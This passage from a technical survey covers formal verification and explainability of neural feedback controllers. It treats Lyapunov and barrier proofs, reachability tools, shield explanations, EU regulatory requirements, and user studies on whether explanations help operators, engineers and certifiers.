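To prove stability, engineers look for a Lyapunov function V, which gives every state a number, like the height of a ball in a bowl. V must be zero at the target, positive everywhere else, and decreasing along every run. If this holds throughout a region that no run leaves, every run that starts there ends at the target. For the one-metre rod under the rule u = 11θ + 2ω, this function works near upright:

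V = 2.2θ² + (θ + ω)²

dV/dt = −2.4θ² − 2ω²

The first line is zero only when the rod is upright and still, and the second line is negative in every other state. Under the rule u = 9θ + 2ω, the same V increases at a rate of 1.6θ² whenever the rod leans without turning. The rod falls under that rule, so no other V would work either.

Nobody can do this algebra by hand for a sizable network, so developers often train a second network to serve as V. Training can only make the conditions hold at sampled states, so a program must then check all the states in between. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) explains how one such program works. It takes a box of states and replaces every curved function in the controller, the plant and V with straight-line bounds above and below it. If the bounds prove that V decreases, the program is finished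 with that box. Otherwise it cuts the box in two and checks each half. It can handle tens of thousands of boxes at once.

The difficulty grows quickly with the number of state variables. Cutting each variable into ten intervals gives 10,000 boxes for four variables and a trillion for twelve. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling*, trained controllers and Lyapunov functions together for systems of increasing size, then checked each as rigorously as they could:

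| System | State variables | Strongest result | Time for the proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum and three other small systems | 2 | Stability proved | 3 to 4 seconds |
| Rod on a cart | 4 | Stability proved | 21 hours |
| Drone moving in a vertical plane | 6 | Proof that runs starting in a certain set stay in it | 58 hours |
| Drone moving in three dimensions | 12 | More than a million sampled runs reached the target | No proof |

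The stability proofs do not cover a small set of states around the target. Runs enter this set and never leave it. The result for the six-variable drone is much weaker, because a drone could stay in the set forever without reaching its target.

The last row shows the limits of testing. A million runs without a failure imply, with 95% confidence, a failure rate below about three in a million, provided that future starting states come from the same distribution. Yet a determined search found states where this drone's V did not decrease, so V was not a valid proof. Random tests can also miss real failures that occur only from rare starting states. Cyranka and colleagues, for instance, found periodic orbits by deliberate search, not through random test runs.

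*Hyperlyve* (Yarbrough, Wayment and colleagues, 2026) makes some four-variable proofs faster by checking V in a different way. It builds V from ReLU units, which output zero for a negative input and pass a positive input through unchanged, so the graph of V consists of flat pieces. On each piece, V is lowest at a corner, and checking the corners is enough to prove that V is positive. The slope of V is also constant on each piece, so the only curved functions left to bound are those of the plant and its controller.

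For a pendulum with a neural controller, this took 11 seconds and 37 pieces. For a robot arm with two joints and a controller of four 64-unit layers, it took 53 minutes and 3,010 pieces. The proof for the arm covers joint angles within 22.5 degrees of the target. Three other tools ran out of time or stopped with an error on the arm. Yarbrough and colleagues also proved that checking a V of this kind is co-NP-complete, so a method that is fast in every case is very unlikely to exist.

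### Proofs that a run avoids danger

A stable loop can still pass through a dangerous state on its way to the target. To rule this out, engineers compute reachable sets. They take a set of possible starting states, find a set certain to contain every state the loop could reach one step later, and repeat. If none of these sets contains an unsafe state, the loop is safe for the number of steps computed.

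The computed sets are larger than the true ones because exact sets are too hard to compute, and feedback can make the excess grow. In the earlier example, the plant's next state is s + a, the policy is a = −0.5s, and s starts between −1 and 1. The true range halves at every step. A tool that bounds s and a separately ignores that a positive s always comes with a negative a, so after one step it allows any state from −1.5 to 1.5. After ten steps, its bounds are about ±58, while the true bounds are about ±0.001. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (2026) reports that early methods, which passed bounds on the network to a separate tool for the plant, often had large overestimation errors.

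Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Closing the Loop*, reduce this error by bounding the network and the plant together. They tested their program on 12 standard problems in which a controller must reach a goal or avoid unsafe states. In four of these the stated property is false, so they only computed the reachable sets. They proved the property in six of the other eight. One of the six, a car following another, has six state variables and took half a second. No tool in the comparison could handle a drone with 12 state variables over 50 steps, and Akinwande and colleagues still call scalability the central obstacle. *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) likewise describes reachability analysis as suffering from "the curse of dimensionality".

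A barrier function can prove safety without following a run step by step. Cao, Song and colleagues (2026), in *LLM2Cert*, give an example with two state variables, where runs start within 0.6 of the origin and the unsafe states lie in a disc of radius 1 around the point (2, 2). The barrier function is

W = 1 − x₁² − x₂²

which is zero on a circle of radius 1 around the origin, positive inside it and negative outside. Under the chosen controller, W increases at a rate of at least 0.3 everywhere on the circle. A run can therefore never cross it from the inside, and the unsafe disc lies wholly outside.

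This proof also explains why the system is safe, in a form an engineer can draw. A language model proposed W and the controller, and automatic solvers and the proof checker Lean verified them. The method succeeded on 81 of 105 problems. However, its controllers are short formulas, and a barrier function for a neural controller may itself be a neural network that nobody can interpret.

### Does a proved controller still need an explanation?

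If a proof shows that the rod will stay up from every state in a region, a heatmap or an approximate surrogate cannot make that property more certain. But the proof's value is still limited by the range of properties that engineers can express and the difficulty of building a correct model of the environment. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2026) lists both problems alongside scalability.

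Someone has to think of a property before anyone can prove it. A proof that Bezold and colleagues' compressed-air network keeps the pressure below 8 bar, for example, would leave open whether the network wears out the fixed-speed compressor by switching it too often. An explanation can help by drawing attention to behaviour the engineers had not expected, which they can then forbid and check that the network avoids.

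A proof depends just as much on the plant model. The Lyapunov function above assumes that the push follows the reading immediately. If the delay is longer than 0.18 seconds, the rod falls, even though the proof is correct. Akinwande and colleagues replace continuous motion with small discrete steps, so their proofs are about an approximation of the plant. In one benchmark from *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026), a small network trained to approximate a drone's motion replaces the equations of physics. A proof for that benchmark would apply to a real drone only as far as the network approximates the drone's motion accurately.

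Engineers can account for some uncertainty in the proof. Li and colleagues give a version of the Lyapunov conditions for disturbances of limited size. If the Lyapunov function V loses at least a tenth of its value at each step and a disturbance adds back at most 0.02, V stays below 0.2 in any run where it starts below 0.2. The limit of 0.02 is still an assumption, and a strong enough gust would exceed it.

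An operator who may have to take over needs to know whether a proof's assumptions still hold. If the proof assumes no disturbances, V should never rise while those assumptions hold, so the operator could monitor V. A rise would mean that something was wrong, but the operator could not tell from V alone whether a sensor had failed or the load had changed, and might need to respond differently in each case.

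If a controller causes an accident despite a safety proof, at least one of the proof's assumptions was false or the plant had left the region the proof covers. The investigator has to find out which. It could help to replay the run while varying the assumptions listed in the proof, for example with a different delay or a weaker motor.

A failed proof also needs diagnosis, because when a reachable set touches an unsafe state, the controller may be unsafe or the set may just be too large. Yarbrough and colleagues' program returns states where V breaks a condition, and it returned 15 for one trial V for the pendulum. They use these states to retrain V and leave the controller unchanged, since a controller can be stable even if a particular V doesn't prove it.

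Woods, Ryan and Alexander (2026) argue in *Causal Explanations from the Geometric Properties of ReLU Neural Networks* that an outside regulator's safety guarantee will not necessarily make users trust a system if they cannot ask why it acted as it did. They did not test this claim.

### Explaining a guard

When a network is too large to verify, engineers can add a shield, a runtime guard that restricts the network to a list of permitted actions in each state. Its guarantee holds for any network, as long as the model of the environment used to build the shield is correct. But a shield is usually a large table, so an operator cannot see why it blocked a command. *Explainably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Rieder, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) explains the table with a hierarchy of decision trees.

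They start with a model of the plant that has finitely many states and known probabilities. For each action in each state, an algorithm computes the risk, meaning the probability of an accident if the controller takes that action and then always takes the safest one available. The user sets a limit on acceptable risk, which divides the states into four classes:

- Safe: every action is within the limit.
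- Critical: some actions are within the limit and others exceed it.
- Dangerous: every action exceeds the limit, but no accident has happened yet.
- Unsafe: the safety rule is already broken.

The shield permits every action within the limit. In a dangerous state it permits only the least risky one.

The first tree shows why a state belongs to its class. For a critical or dangerous state, a second tree shows which actions the shield permits there. If the user asks about a blocked action, a third tree shows the most likely ways it leads to an accident. It includes more of these until their combined probability exceeds the limit.

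Suppose a car is at position 3 and an obstacle is at position 7. The first tree classifies the state as critical because the distance is between 3 and 10 metres. The second allows only braking because the distance is under 5 metres. The third shows that keeping the same speed would take the car to position 5, from which even braking would lead to a collision within two steps.

The researchers compared the hierarchy with the original table and with a single tree for the whole shield. The tasks were simulated highway driving and keeping an aircraft on the centreline of a taxiway:

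| Task | Size of the shield's table | Nodes in a single tree | Nodes in the first tree | Average nodes in a second tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two lanes, fixed speed | 358 | 7 | 7 | 3 |
| Two lanes, variable speed | 3,553 | 113 | 9 | 33 |
| Three lanes, fixed speed | 8,355 | 18 | 17 | 2.5 |
| Three lanes, variable speed | 232,216 | 555 | 57 | 45 |
| Taxiing, first version | 1,105 | 39 | 21 | 6 |
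| Taxiing, second version | 1,107 | 37 | 33 | 5 |

The hierarchy helps most when the car can change speed. In the largest task, a user reads one path through a tree of 57 nodes and another through a tree of about 45, instead of searching a single tree of 555 nodes. When speeds are fixed, the single tree is already small, so the hierarchy adds little.

These trees reproduce the shield exactly, so they avoid the fidelity problems of surrogates fitted to a network. They are small partly because an engineer supplies useful quantities, such as the distance to the nearest vehicle. Rieder and colleagues measured explainability by the number of nodes and left a user study to future work. Learning a tree took at least 1.3 seconds in the highway tasks, which is too slow for a driver in an emergency, although engineers could prepare the second trees in advance.

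The explanation also covers only the guard. It can show why the guard stopped the car from accelerating, but not why the network would otherwise have accelerated, or why it selected one permitted action over another. The method also needs a finite model, so a plant described by continuous quantities such as voltages and angles must first be divided into discrete states.

### Explanations from a network's exact regions

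Woods and colleagues explain the network without using a surrogate. They rely on the same property of ReLU units that speeds up the checking of V, which is that each unit is either on or off for any given input. All the inputs that produce the same on/off pattern form a region with flat sides, and within that region the network's output is a single linear function of the input.

One method explains why a network chose an action by recording which units are on and writing one inequality for each unit. It adds the condition that the chosen action scores higher than every other. Then it solves one small optimisation problem per inequality to remove any that the others already imply. The remaining inequalities describe a set of states in which the network is certain to choose the same action.

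To explain why the network did not choose another action, the method searches the same region for a state in which the network would choose that action. If there is none, it switches one unit on or off and searches the neighbouring region, then tries every pair of units, and so on. When it finds a region in which the network would choose the other action, the explanation is the set of inequalities that separate the two regions.

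For example, a small pendulum controller has two ReLU units. One computes 20θ + 2ω, the score for pushing right, and the other computes −20θ − 2ω, the score for pushing left. When the rod leans 2 degrees to the right without turning (θ = 2°, ω = 0), only the first unit is on, and the network pushes right because 20θ + 2ω is positive. The left score can't exceed the right score while only the first unit is on, so the search has to switch both units. It then finds that the network would have pushed left if 20θ + 2ω had been negative. At this lean, the rod would have to be turning left at more than 20 degrees per second, which matches the altered-state counterfactual for this rule.

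Explaining the chosen action requires solving about as many small optimisation problems as the network has units, which is manageable. Explaining why the network did not choose another action can require a search of up to 2ⁿ steps for a network with n units. Woods and colleagues expect the search to end much sooner in practice, but they report no experiments. The search also measures distance by the number of units switched, so the first region it finds may not require the smallest change in the rod's angle or speed.

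The method applies to fully connected ReLU networks that choose among discrete actions, not to controllers that output continuous voltages. An exact explanation can also be too long to read. For a network with the 132 inputs and 256 hidden units of the DIII-D plasma controller, it could contain 256 inequalities with 132 terms each before simplification. Woods and colleagues acknowledge that such explanations are "arguably not very satisfying" and suggest training networks with fewer connections.

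Listing every region would give an exact global explanation, but the list could be very long. Yarbrough and colleagues counted 734 regions in a lunar-landing network with two layers of 64 units, and 6,370,164 in another control network with two layers of 256. Their program listed the larger set in under 16 minutes, but that list is too long for a person to read.

Even a short list of regions would describe only the network. To find out whether the rod stays up, an engineer would have to combine the network's formula in each region with the equations of the plant, as a stability proof does.

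### What European regulators ask for

In 2024, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency published a concept paper with guidance on machine learning systems that assist people or work in a team with them. The agency treats explainability as a separate objective, in addition to evidence that the system performs as intended. Engineers, certifiers and accident investigators need to understand how the system produces its results. Crew members need understandable, task-relevant information in time to use it. The agency also asks for monitoring of whether inputs stay within the range the system was designed for, and for recordings that investigators can use. The guidance is not binding law, and the 2024 edition does not cover reinforcement learning, the method used to train most of the tokamak controllers.

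Article 13 of the EU's AI Act, which is binding, requires the makers of high-risk systems to design them so that the organisations using them can interpret the output and use it appropriately. Under Article 14, the people who oversee such a system must be able to understand its abilities and limits, notice anomalies, guard against relying on it too much, and override or stop it. The Act does not prescribe a method of explanation.

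High-risk systems include safety components in road traffic and in the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. A neural controller that protects a power grid could fall under these articles. Aircraft and cars come under their own safety laws, which must take the Act's requirements into account. The Act also gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions that affect them, but this right does not cover critical infrastructure.

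These duties do not apply yet. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amendment had postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists, such as critical infrastructure, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already need safety approval.

None of the methods described so far would meet all of these demands alone. A stability proof gives overseers one precise limit, the region from which the controller can recover, but does not help them interpret a particular command. Attribution scores estimate each input's influence on a command but do not show whether the command is safe. The shield trees come closest to what an operator needs because they show the current level of risk, the permitted actions and the likely consequences of a blocked action, but no one has tested whether operators could understand them in time. VIPER replaces the network with a checked decision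 tree, which would give a certifier a controller that is both readable and covered by a proof, but only for tasks where a small tree performs well enough.

None of the studies of these methods reports that an authority has certified a neural controller based on an explanation. Woods and colleagues, who had help from the UK's Maritime and Coastguard Agency, say they still need feedback from users and regulators to judge whether their explanations are suitable for ships or other uses.

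## Do explanations help the people who use, debug or approve controllers?

An explanation can match a controller exactly and still not help an operator, engineer or certifier. Researchers test whether it helps by giving it to some people and not to others, then comparing how well the two groups do at a task.

### What researchers can measure

The simplest task is to predict the controller's next action, such as which way it will push a leaning rod. In a closed loop, it is also useful to ask how the run will end, because someone can predict the next push correctly without foreseeing that the rod will fall. *Demonstration Based Explainable AI for Learning from Demonstration Methods* (2024) had participants predict the action of a robot on a grid in five random states and, separately, whether it would finish at the preferred goal, the other goal or neither. *CausalXRL* (2026) asked people what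 would happen a few steps after a given state in a strategy game.

Finding faults is close to an engineer's work. Participants could, for example, compare the rules u = 9θ + 2ω and u = 11θ + 2ω and say which one drops the rod. For an operator, the important skill may be knowing when to take over. Researchers would have to count needless takeovers as well as missed ones, because a person who always takes over never misses a failure. Researchers can also measure how well a person and a controller perform together, for example by timing how fast they finish a job.

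Many studies also ask people how much they trust the controller. A good explanation should raise trust in the rule that keeps the rod up and lower trust in the rule that drops it. If it raises trust in both, the questionnaire results will look like a success, but the operator will be slower to step in when the rod starts to fall.

### Describing an agent and predicting its actions

In an early experiment reported in *Transparency and Explanation in Deep Reinforcement Learning Neural Networks* (2018), people watched clips of Pacman and judged whether a set of saliency maps belonged to the same clip. They could generally match the maps to the clips. The maps therefore contain information about the scene, but a person could match them by the positions of the bright objects without knowing why Pacman moved.

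Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, set a harder test for 124 people with no training in AI. Their agent played a simple strategy game in which it had to attack one of four quadrants of a map at each decision. It estimated the return separately for six types of reward, such as damage to enemies and damage to friends, and chose the action with the highest total:

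Q(s, a) = Q₁(s, a) + Q₂(s, a) + … + Q₆(s, a)

The researchers drew each term as a bar, so people could compare two actions and see which type of reward made the agent prefer one over the other. Participants saw these bars, saliency maps, both or neither. At each of 14 decisions, they predicted the agent's target before seeing its choice and the explanation. At the end, they described how the agent worked.

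Only the group that saw both explanations gave significantly better descriptions than the group that saw neither. No group improved at predicting the agent during the session. At three decisions, the people with both explanations were the least accurate and those with none were the most accurate. Some people with both tried to weigh everything they had seen, while others reached the right answer with a simple rule such as "it attacks the weakest enemy". The group with both explanations also ran out of time 17 times, compared with 10 times for the other three groups combined.

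The agent wrongly expected heavy penalties for hitting friends even when it attacked enemies, because it had sometimes acted at random during training and hit friends. Only eight participants mentioned this fault, and all eight had seen the reward bars. That is promising for debugging, although most people who saw the bars did not mention the fault, and nobody had asked them to look for one. To draw such bars for a deployed plasma controller, engineers would have to keep its critic and train it on separate types of reward.

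### Teaching a policy by example

People can also learn a policy from demonstrations. *Closed-loop Reasoning about Counterfactuals to Improve Policy Transparency* (Lee, Admoni and Simmons, 2023) describes choosing each demonstration to contradict what the learner probably expects. In its example, a delivery robot's penalty for crossing mud equals the penalty for three steps. The robot first takes a two-step detour around some mud. A learner who expected it to go straight through can infer that the penalty for mud is at least that of two steps, but may now expect the robot to avoid mud however long the detour. The next demonstration should therefore show the robot crossing mud that would take four extra steps to avoid. The learner is doing informally what inverse optimal control does by computer.

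The same researchers tested this way of choosing demonstrations on 216 people in *Reasoning about Counterfactuals to Improve Human Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022). Participants knew what the robot gained or lost points for, but not how many, and had to predict its path in new grids. On hard grids, people who saw these demonstrations found the best path 44% of the time, against 37% for people who saw demonstrations chosen by an older method. On easy grids they did worse, at 83% against 90%, and there was no significant difference overall.

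Adapting the lesson to each person's mistakes worked better. *Closed-loop Teaching via Demonstrations to Improve Policy Transparency* (2024) compared three lessons with the same median number of demonstrations and tests, using data from 204 people. It measured regret, which is how many fewer points the predicted path would earn than the robot's own.

| Lesson | Average regret |
|---|---|
| Fixed demonstrations | 0.42 |
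| Demonstrations, tests and corrections | 0.29 |
| The same, plus new demonstrations and tests after mistakes | 0.24 |

Only the difference between the first and last lessons was statistically significant, and most of it came from the harder of two tasks. In that task, people who received tests and corrections but no extra demonstrations gave their lesson lower usability ratings than people who only watched gave theirs. Their predictions were no worse overall, so the ratings were a poor guide to how well the lessons worked.

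Narayan (2025) found in *Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples* that correcting wrong demonstrations and explaining their reasoning helped people remember the policy. *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2025) found that a new kind of policy summary helped 20 people answer questions about how teams of agents coordinated.

The robots in the experiments by Lee and colleagues always took the best path for a simple reward. A trained network may not take the best path for its reward, so a person who had learned that reward perfectly could still predict the wrong actions.

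### Working alongside a controller

When a person works with a controller, an explanation can change what the person does, which changes the controller's next inputs. The explanation can also distract the person at a bad moment. A test with recordings would not show either effect.

*The Utility of Explainable AI in Ad Hoc Human-Machine Teaming* (Paleja, Ghuy and colleagues, 2022) reports one experiment of each kind in the building game Minecraft. A software helper collected materials while a human player built a house. The helper gave no explanation, displayed a short phrase about its current decision, or displayed the whole decision tree it was following.

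In the first experiment, 48 people watched the game and answered questions every two minutes. Both explanations helped them understand the helper's decisions, but only the tree helped them predict its behaviour.

In the second, 30 people played the game themselves, and the tree lost its advantage. The researchers divided the players by how fast they had built the house alone. The 13 slower players finished sooner with the short phrases than with no explanation, but the tree did not help them. The 17 faster players took longer when they had explanations. Paleja and colleagues suggest that these players already understood the helper well enough, so reading about it took more time than it saved. The researchers based this division on the data instead of planning it in advance, which makes the result less certain.

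Both fast and slow players rated the helper with the tree as more intelligent and a better teammate than the helper with no explanation, even though the tree slowed some of them down. Researchers relying on ratings would have recommended the tree to those players too.

The helper followed small trees that the researchers had written by hand. In *Evaluating XAI Support From A Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning Policy in Human-Agent Collaboration*, Fernandes and Sardinha (2026) repeated the idea with trained networks in Overcooked, a game in which two cooks share a kitchen. One network picks a subtask, such as fetching an onion, and others carry it out. The agent announces the chosen subtask as its explanation, so the explanation comes directly from its decision. In the experiment, 14 people received no explanations, 14 read them and 10 heard them.

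Over four short games, people without explanations averaged 125 points and those with them averaged 114, a difference that could easily be chance. Scores rose by 9.3 points per game with explanations and 4.6 without, but this difference was not statistically significant either. Fernandes and Sardinha suggest that explanations may help people adapt faster. However, if scores rose steadily, the group with explanations was about 18 points behind in the first game and 4 behind in the last, so they may only have been recovering from a worse start.

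The clearest effect was on how people felt about the agent. On a seven-point scale for their bond with it, those who heard explanations averaged 3.2, compared with 4.3 for those who read them and 4.7 for those who had none. The first network chooses a subtask again at every time step, so the agent could announce one subtask and then do another. Each announcement correctly reported the current choice, but people expected the agent to follow through on it. One participant who read the messages noticed the mismatch and began to watch the agent's actions instead of relying on its announcements.

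### Approving a specification

A safety proof is useful only if someone has checked that it proves the right property. Engineers often write such properties in temporal logic, which states what must hold and when. For example, G[470,491](z < 1.69) means that z must stay below 1.69 from time 470 to time 491.

In *STL*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) tested whether people can check these formulas. They showed 62 participants a specification for one team's moves in a game of capture the flag, along with the starting position. Participants had to decide whether every plan that met the specification would win, some would lose, or no plan could meet it. They were right 45% of the time on average, compared with the 33% expected from random guessing.

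Participants usually recognised valid specifications. But when a specification allowed the team to lose, they called it valid more often than not, which is the most dangerous mistake for someone approving a controller. Siu and colleagues suggest that participants may have found one winning plan and stopped looking for losing ones.

Participants saw the specifications as formulas, English text or decision trees. They tended to prefer the text, but the format made no significant difference to their accuracy. Familiarity with formal methods helped somewhat, but the 13 participants who had it were just as confident when they were wrong as when they were right. The participants were new to the task, and practice at finding rule violations might help. Training in the logic alone does not prevent mistakes, since *Little Tricky Logic* (Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues, 2022) found common misunderstandings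 of a related logic among students and researchers who already knew it.

Siu and colleagues also reviewed 25 papers that describe temporal logic as interpretable. None had tested this on anyone but its authors.

### Measuring readability without people

User studies are slow and expensive, so some researchers use substitutes. *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs* (Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues, 2025) proposes estimating the effort of working out an action by hand from the time a computer takes to choose it, and the effort of reading the whole program from its size in bytes. A deep decision tree can do badly on size but well on time, because each action uses only one path through the tree.

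Both measurements are misleading if a software library hides the computation, because a one-line call to a network looks as simple as a one-line call to a tree. Kohler and colleagues therefore first rewrite each policy as plain arithmetic and if-statements that run one after another. Without this step, policies of the same type got almost the same score whatever their size. The scores of the rewritten policies led to conclusions similar to those of earlier user studies, but the researchers did not test the scores on new participants.

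These scores measure how easily someone could compute a controller's command. That is only part of understanding the controller, because the command's effect also depends on the plant. Size may also be a poor guide to how well people perform. In the experiment by Siu and colleagues, specifications ranged from 17 to 49 symbols, and neither length nor nesting depth significantly predicted whether people judged them correctly.

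Researchers have also used language models in place of people. Lopez-Miguel and colleagues had six of them rate the ORCAID rules and rival surrogates from 1 to 5 on 15 questions. For the car in the valley, ORCAID's rules averaged 4.3 and an ordinary tree 2.1. For HalfCheetah, the tree scored slightly higher, at 3.0 against 2.6. The researchers did not check whether people agree with these ratings, and left that to future work. Even if people do agree, a high rating doesn't show that an explanation helps, since people preferred English text that did not make them more accurate. A more informative test would give a model only the explanation and score its predictions of the controller's actions, though researchers would still have to compare its errors with people's.

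Yin and colleagues report a "simulated user experiment" for their fuzzy rules, but it is weaker evidence. It describes how an imagined engineer would work through the explanations of a pendulum controller, and does not test whether a person or a model would understand the controller better afterwards.

### Who took part, and whether the loop was live

| Experiment | Participants | What they had to understand | Live closed loop? |
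|---|---|---|---|
| Anderson and colleagues | 124 people without AI training | A neural network in a strategy game | No, a fixed series of decisions |
| *Reasoning about Counterfactuals* and *Closed-loop Teaching* | 216 and 206 people recruited online | Best paths on a grid | No, demonstrations |
| Siu and colleagues | 62 people, some trained in formal methods | A written specification | No, a still picture |
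| Paleja and colleagues, first experiment | 48 people | Hand-written decision trees | No, they only watched |
| Paleja and colleagues, second experiment | 30 Minecraft players | The same trees | Yes |
| Fernandes and Sardinha | 38 people, mostly experienced gamers | Trained networks | Yes |

None of these experiments used a physical plant, tested takeovers or recruited plant operators. The closest evidence for operators comes from the two live games. An experienced operator may resemble the faster Minecraft players, so a display that helps a trainee could slow the operator down. The closest evidence for engineers comes from the eight people who noticed a fault with the help of reward bars, and the closest for certifiers comes from the test of written specifications.

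The games were also slow compared with many controlled machines. Each written message in Overcooked stayed on the screen for four seconds, long enough for a small lean of an uncontrolled one-metre rod to double about 18 times. An operator could not use such a message to correct a fall that had begun, and would need it earlier, while there was still time to decide whether to keep the controller running.
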